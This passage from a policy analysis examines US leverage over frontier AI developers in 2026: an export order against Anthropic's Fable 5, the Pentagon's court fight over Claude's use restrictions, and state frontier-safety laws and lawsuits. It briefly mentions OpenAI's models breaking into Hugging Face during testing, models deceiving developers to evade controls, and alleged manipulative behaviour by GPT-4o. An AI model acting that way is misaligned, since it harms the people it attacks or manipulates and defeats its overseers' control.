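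We can roughly estimate how likely an order had to seem for complying to make sense, if we assume that each day without general sales cost OpenAI the same amount and ignore goodwill. Complying delayed general sales by 13 days. If OpenAI expected an order to stop sales for 18 days, complying made sense only if it thought the chance of an order was above 72% (13 divided by 18). If it expected a 60-day shutdown, a 22% chance was enough. Nobody outside the government knew in June how long Fable 5 would be gone, so the lack of an end date may have worried OpenAI more than a shutdown known to last 18 days would have.

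OpenAI also had other reasons to agree. It was helping the administration develop a process for future releases, and it too had filed confidentially to sell shares. A short delay was a much smaller request than withdrawing a model that customers were already using. OpenAI said it agreed in order to get a wider release sooner, which is compatible with fearing an order but does not prove that it feared one. It might well have agreed to a delay even if the government had never sent Anthropic a letter, though perhaps it would not have agreed to let officials approve its customers.

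Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

### Why the order worked, and what weakens it

The order to Anthropic was fast and named two models, and defying it could have led to criminal charges. Compliance was also easy to check, because anyone with an account could see whether Fable 5 was still available. A secret training run would be much harder to detect. These advantages were enough to make Anthropic withdraw a product it was selling, which is one of the strong demands.

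A similar order may give officials less leverage next time. Anthropic had to shut out Americans only because it could not tell which users were American. HSF Kramer notes that during the dispute Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can check nationality could obey a similar order and keep selling to Americans, though it would still lose its foreign customers, and its foreign researchers would lose access to the model.

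Using this power also has downsides for the government. Security teams in allied countries lost a tool they had been using to find flaws in their software. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Developers know this too, so they are less likely to believe a threat to keep a model off the market for many months.

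The order was not based on a published standard. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had used, what criteria would lead him to restore access, and whether he had judged every model in the same way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The agreement that ended the dispute did not set one either. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's final letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

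The government also treated rivals unequally. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. It had given Anthropic an order but made only a request to OpenAI, even though OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of its new model, as competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark.

The security concern was probably at least partly real, because the administration also slowed down OpenAI, which had no public feud with it comparable to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the flaw, which gave them more reason to hurry. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the order was consistent with that suspicion.

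This unpredictability also affects leverage. The condition for compliance assumed that a developer that does what the government wants is safe from punishment. If it may face a sanction anyway, with probability q, then it complies only when

C < (p − q) × S + R

In the earlier example, a developer that saw a 30% chance of a $1 billion fine for refusing complied, because complying cost $300 million and refusing had an expected cost of $350 million. If it also sees a 10% chance of being fined after complying, the expected benefit of complying falls to $250 million, which is less than the $300 million cost, so it refuses.

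Anthropic's experience suggests that q is not zero. The company let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the release and still received the order three days after it. Developers that draw this lesson may put more effort into staying on good terms with officials than into improving safeguards, because good relations could lower q and better safeguards might not.

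## Could the Pentagon make Anthropic change its terms of use?

Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon when the export letter arrived in June 2026. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had pressed the company throughout the previous winter to let the military use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop two. It has kept both despite a ban, a blacklisting and a defeat in a federal appeals court.

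### What the Pentagon wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon had told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to replace every restriction with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), her final ruling on one of the two lawsuits that followed.

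Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection against it.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the two restrictions barely limited what the military planned to do. The dispute was about who would decide which uses were allowed if those plans changed.

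In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, little more than one day of revenue at the rate Anthropic reached by the third quarter of 2026. The demand was still a strong one because Anthropic would have lost control over how its AI was used, including for purposes that nobody had thought of when they signed.

### What the government threatened and did

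Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier found to endanger national security, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

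Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and his own ban on contractors.

| Measure | What it did or would have done | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Pentagon business | Moves the military's work to other suppliers | Well advanced by June; Lin left the Pentagon free to do this |
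| Ban across the government | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
| Ban on contractors | Forbade the military's suppliers to do any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Lin struck it down in August |
| Designation under section 4713 | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for it | An appeals court upheld it in September; Anthropic wants a rehearing |
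| Defense Production Act | Would have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |

Only the Defense Production Act would have directly forced Anthropic to do what the Pentagon wanted. The 1950 Act lets the president make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. It is doubtful whether that power reaches as far as Hegseth suggested, because making a company fill an order first is different from making it sell on terms it has never offered.

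A new contract might not have been enough either, because Claude's training also leads it to refuse some tasks. Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software; it has to train a replacement. An order to remove those refusals could therefore have required the company to build a different product.

Hegseth's two threats also weakened each other, because using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a danger. By raising both in one meeting, he showed Anthropic how much the Pentagon valued Claude.

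### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Section 3252, which applies to the military, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Challenges to a section 4713 designation go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

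Lin, a judge in San Francisco, suspended both bans and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

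In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had not let it respond first. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

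The government's account of the danger changed too. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it had no technical means to do this, the government's lawyers argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

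Michael maintained that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a legal basis, because Lin's court had no power over the section 4713 designation.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. Katsas rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not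 for its opinions.

The two courts disagree less about the technology than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic cannot access a model that the Pentagon is running, but any refusals Anthropic trained into the model remain. The majority's worry is therefore compatible with Lin's findings. It is less obvious that a supplier "manipulates" a product by selling one that refuses some tasks, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The technology industry association CCIA also objects, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

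On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other work.

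### The case for the Pentagon

A buyer can normally choose its suppliers and the terms of purchase. Lin accepted this, and her rulings did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

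The Pentagon's concern about Anthropic's limits is reasonable. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of them. A commander would not want an operation to depend on that call. The Pentagon also has trouble checking the models it buys. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too enormous and opaque to evaluate like hardware, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*.

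There is a democratic argument as well. Voters can remove a president who misuses military AI, but they cannot remove the head of Anthropic.

These arguments justify buying from another company, and perhaps keeping Claude out of contractors' military work. They do not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes boots for the army should not use it for accounting.

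### What each side lost

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

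By September, Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Outsiders cannot check that figure. The company kept growing quickly, and government lawyers cited its rising valuation as evidence that it had not suffered much. Lin replied that her injunction had prevented the harm. That is plausible for the two bans but not for the section 4713 designation, which stayed in force.

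The Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, but it found other suppliers. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon and its contractors had until 29 September to remove the rest. Michael said OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption.

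Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, a rule that applies equally to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. He told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei, who was not a neutral judge because he had just lost the Pentagon's business, dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

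Anthropic's refusal therefore limited the military's use of Claude but probably had little effect on its use of AI overall. The refusal did win Anthropic some goodwill among employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, some of whom filed a brief supporting it.

The surviving designation may do more damage than its wording suggests. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on military work. If many do so, the Pentagon will get part of the wider boycott that Lin forbade.

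### Why Anthropic held out

The designation had a weaker legal basis than the export letter, at least under section 3252, but the letter was legally doubtful too. The time available to sue probably mattered more. Lin suspended the broadest measures 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. The export controls lasted 18 days, so a court working at the same speed would have ruled after they ended. The letter also took effect immediately, while the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude.

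Suppose Anthropic expected the full set of measures to cost it $3 billion, but thought there was an 80% chance that a court would block them before they did much harm. Its expected loss would have been only $600 million. Much of the threat's force came from measures that went far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, and a court was most likely to block those.

Anthropic could also obey the designation and both bans without changing its terms. But to obey the export letter, it had to cut off customers, which was what the government wanted. A buyer can make refusal expensive, but if the seller accepts the loss, the buyer has little left to threaten once it has stopped buying.

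Giving in might not have ended the dispute. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. If a developer is equally likely to be sanctioned whether or not it complies, p and q in the earlier condition are equal, and the threat gives it no reason to comply. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that a deal might have settled the matter, but Anthropic could not be sure.

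The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some protection. Michael said in May that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be again (Washington Technology, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In April, even though the section 4713 designation was in force, the administration was reportedly still letting government employees and contractors use Claude (National Review, *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*). Now that the Pentagon has other suppliers, it can more credibly threaten to drop any one of them.

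Anthropic had also tied its reputation to the two limits. It told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". After statements like that, backing down would have damaged its reputation with staff and customers, so R in the condition for compliance may well have favoured refusing.

But principle cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in the same month. Keeping that pledge could have meant falling behind its rivals, whereas keeping the two military limits risked a fairly small contract and sanctions that Anthropic could fight in court. The company probably found it easier to stand by the principle that threatened its core business less.

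Government purchasing has worked better for smaller demands. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a top secret clearance, and it agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use. A government that wanted better security or more testing could make them conditions of its contracts. Developers would often accept if the business was worth more than the changes cost, but few would pause training for a contract worth a day's revenue.

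## What do US laws require, and how far have developers shaped them?

The Pentagon could bargain only over what it bought, but a law binds all the competing developers it covers at the same time, including those that sell nothing to the government. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, but Congress had not. These laws mostly require what the leading developers had already promised to do, because few of the stronger requirements in earlier versions survived.

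### The three state laws

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, using the same core template as the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

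| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full set of duties | Developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; register with the state | California's main duties, plus a yearly outside audit |
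| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

All three laws concern catastrophic risks, which California defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

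California's SB 53 takes a "very light-touch approach" in which developers need only describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). California does not set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company with weak precautions can comply by describing them accurately.

California also has no routine way of checking those descriptions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will fill part of this gap in 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), auditors there will need technical expertise in model safety, and developers will have to publish a redacted copy of each audit.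 But the auditors will check only that developers follow their own frameworks, without judging how good those frameworks are.

New York's rules could become stricter without a new law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the state's new oversight office may add reporting and publication requirements.

### Making a developer's own promises enforceable

Suppose a developer says in its framework that it will test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons. Before SB 53, releasing an untested model would have damaged the company's reputation and perhaps exposed it to a claim of deception. Doing so now also violates SB 53, which penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025).

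The first public accusation came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released it without the special safeguards that the company's framework called for on models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, according to Fortune (2026). It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

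That defence shows a weakness in this kind of law. If a developer can be fined for breaking a clear promise but can argue its way out of a vague one, its lawyers will prefer vague promises. Many frameworks are already vague, and SB 53 gives companies another reason to keep them that way. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

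In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, which is easier to check. It said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither accusation is known to have led to a fine.

Any fine would also be small compared with a large developer's revenue. At its third-quarter rate in 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and takes in $3 million, the maximum fine for repeat violations in New York and Illinois, about every 24 minutes. If publishing a framework costs a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time, a likely fine of $1 million is still enough to make a reluctant developer publish one. But keeping the promise to pause in the earlier example cost $5 billion, and California would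 have to prove 5,000 violations, at $1 million each, to match that through fines alone.

The law probably has more effect through reputation. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules would be harder to dismiss than a watchdog's accusation, and people suing the company could cite it.

SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. As far as is known, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models injured nobody, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it.

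### What the bills lost

SB 53 replaced a much more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. It would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A draft of SB 53 would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final bill dropped that requirement.

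Legislators weakened SB 53 further to satisfy its opponents. They removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also dropped the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state, so the public learns least about the most advanced models.

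The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so the state could have overridden a developer's decision to sell a product. The law Governor Hochul signed has no such ban. Her amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Removing the ban weakened the law more than cutting the fines did, since even $30 million is only about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

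Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair complaint about the ban on "unreasonable" risks, because companies would have to guess what a court would consider unreasonable. But lobbying mattered too, as Andrews reports that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry.

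CSIS compared six state bills with international and industry frameworks and found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Industry opposition may not be the only reason, because some of the criticism had merit. According to the Carnegie Endowment, one objection to SB 1047 was that its thresholds could miss smaller models that become dangerous through more efficient training. The three state laws also rely on a computing threshold, so the industry got a weaker law and the problem remains.

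### Developers' positions and money

Anthropic supported SB 53. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and several others, including TechNet, opposed it unless it was amended. A trade association can oppose a bill while its members say little about it, so companies' public positions don't fully show what they wanted.

OpenAI's position has changed with the political climate. In 2023 it called for the government to license powerful models, which would have given officials a veto over its business. By mid-2026 it was endorsing the three states' much weaker approach as the basis for a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Elon Musk's xAI was more hostile to a separate California law on disclosing training data, suing to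 block it as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

AI companies and investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light national rules in place of state ones, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic said in February 2026 it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

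These sums are small for the companies but large compared with the penalties. Anthropic's donation was less than three hours of its later revenue, yet it was 20 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. A developer that expects a law to cost it billions can rationally spend far more on preventing the law than it would pay in fines for breaking it. Illinois still passed its audit requirement, though, so spending does not guarantee success.

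### The push to override state law

Since 2025, President Trump and many Republicans in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold federal money from them. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order helped roll back or narrow laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas but did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

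There is a reasonable argument for one national law. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz add a constitutional objection in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025). They argue that states may not burden the national market far more than they benefit their own residents, and that bills in California and New York risked doing so.

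Both objections are weaker for frontier safety laws than for state AI laws in general. The three laws are nearly identical, so a developer can write one framework for all of them. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026), so large developers are unlikely to leave them. An override would mainly prevent states from adding stronger requirements later, as Illinois did with audits.

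Whether Congress overrides the state laws therefore matters less than what replaces them. If Congress overrode them without imposing comparable duties, developers could abandon their frameworks without legal consequences. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would build on the states' approach and make it national, according to Goodwin (2026).

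### When OpenAI needed permission

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained more from OpenAI because it needed them to accept a restructuring plan that would let it raise money more easily. OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorneys general supervise charities' assets and could have gone to court to stop the plan.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's original restructuring plan and then a revised one. Both states let the restructuring proceed in October 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had won concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritise safety. OpenAI also promised to stay in California, which has more to do with jobs and taxes than with safety.

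Delaware's conditions dealt more directly with who runs the company. The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit board's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

These demands are strong because they limit the company's control over its own decisions. OpenAI accepted them because the officials could have blocked the restructuring by withholding their consent. They did not have to find a violation or persuade OpenAI that it would be punished.

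This kind of leverage is hard to repeat. The officials lost most of it when they consented, although they can still enforce the conditions. It also depended on OpenAI's history as a charity, which Anthropic, Google and Meta do not share. The power to halt a release belongs to OpenAI's own directors, so the states have made it easier for the company to restrain itself but cannot force it to.

### The proposals of late 2026

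After the summer's incidents, politicians and developers proposed federal laws with much stronger demands than the states had passed.

| Proposal | Strong demands | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September | Government power to block a release; a duty of care | Companies could go to court; negotiators had published no text |
| OpenAI's proposals, September and November | Shared safety checks before developers build more capable models | No stated thresholds |
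| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Court power to block a release | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's plan, November | Government power to block risky training; a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | No general pause |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | A ban on superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences | Depends on how the law defines superintelligence |

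The Senate draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This duty could burden developers more than the government's power to block a release. Officials would probably use that power rarely, but the duty would apply to every model covered by the law, and a court might later decide that a company had not done enough. The draft would also override state laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

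Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington to stop the model's release, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The judge could block the release only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

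Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal department and agency from suspending a model. That bar and the requirement to convince a judge would probably prevent another export letter like the one that took Fable 5 off the market in June. Under the draft, officials would have had to show that a bypass of Fable 5's filters created an imminent risk of catastrophe, and the public evidence suggests they would have lost. The draft would give the government a clear legal power over releases but remove a faster one it had already used.

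Another weakness is that developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the evaluators stayed independent. Lorica compares this to the way credit rating agencies were paid before the financial crisis, when they gave top grades to bad mortgage securities and collected fees from the banks selling them. Safety advocates also thought Anthropic's draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the part overriding state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

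Amodei's November plan goes much further than the draft Anthropic was circulating six weeks earlier. It would let the government stop training as well as releases, and it includes a 60-to-90-day wait, which Anthropic has tried in a shorter form. Anthropic may have changed its mind after more incidents and an election that favoured regulation. It may also be easier to support a strong measure in an essay than in a bill, which has to define "risky training" and could become law.

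The new Congress meets in January 2027. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that its members want tougher rules, but that a bill must also survive a possible veto by Trump, whose administration prefers light regulation. To become law over the next two years, a bill will therefore probably need either his support or enough Republican votes to override a veto, so the least demanding proposals have the best chance.

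### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means companies turning regulation to their own advantage. Critics use the term for two different accusations. One is that leading developers want burdensome rules because these will hurt smaller rivals more. The other is that they support weak rules to prevent strong ones.

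The first accusation fits the state laws poorly, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue avoid most of the duties. It better fits a federal law with resident evaluators and mandatory assessments, which a company with $60 billion in revenue can afford more easily than one with $600 million. But a wait before using new models in research would slow the leaders most, because they have the strongest models. Trailing developers could use the time to catch up.

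There is more evidence for the second accusation. Legislators removed audit requirements and cut fines after industry opposition, and OpenAI endorsed the resulting approach. Anthropic's draft would restrict the government's existing powers. Experts also move between advising governments and working for developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, lists 18 writers and advisers. One has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. Their advice may still have been sound, but people who hope to work for a developer may hesitate to recommend rules it would oppose.

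Supporters of the laws can reply that companies know far more about their models than legislators do, so rules written without the companies' input may be useless. The guide argues that SB 53 can produce the evidence needed for better rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments support starting with disclosure, but neither explains why the fines had to be so small or why California dropped its audits.

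A developer's support for a law is therefore weak evidence that the law is bad or that it demands much. The company's position on a provision that would have changed one of its own recent decisions is more informative. Amodei's proposed wait is such a provision, since Anthropic's own wait is much shorter.

### What courts can do without a new law

In mid-November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the summer's security incidents. Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office,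 *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Bonta also called OpenAI a "public nuisance", as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water or safe streets. A court that finds one can order the company to stop it or pay to fix it. In 2019, three paint makers agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint they had sold decades earlier.

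These claims do not depend on SB 53, so its $1 million cap does not limit them. Deception claims could be especially awkward for developers. Older consumer law lets officials sue if the safety practices a company publishes are misleading, and the company cannot avoid that risk by saying nothing, because state law requires it to publish them.

OpenAI can answer that it disclosed the break-in, paused training and improved its security. The state will also have to show that OpenAI's conduct harmed or threatened the public as a whole, not just the few companies its models attacked. Judges have sometimes refused to extend nuisance law to new products.

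But the case avoids one of the hardest problems in AI liability. Lorica asks how a court can separate a flaw in a model from a business's own mistakes when the business builds a product on someone else's model and the product causes harm. OpenAI was running its own models in its own tests when they broke into Hugging Face, so it can't blame a customer.

Other lawsuits concern products already on sale. In November 2025, seven suits in California accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The claims include wrongful death. If juries accept them, ignoring internal warnings will become much more expensive, and developers will have more reason to spend a few more weeks testing. But managers could also start discouraging staff from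 writing warnings down.

Florida is suing to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" under existing consumer protection and common law, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. A personal judgment might worry him more than a larger one against the company.

Damages usually arrive years after the decision that caused the harm, so a developer racing to release its next model may care little about a judgment in 2030. But a judge can act before trial by issuing a temporary order called a preliminary injunction. If California persuaded a court to order OpenAI to stop certain kinds of training until it had better monitoring, the state would have used laws that predate ChatGPT to impose one of the strongest demands on a developer.

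## What can the European Union compel?

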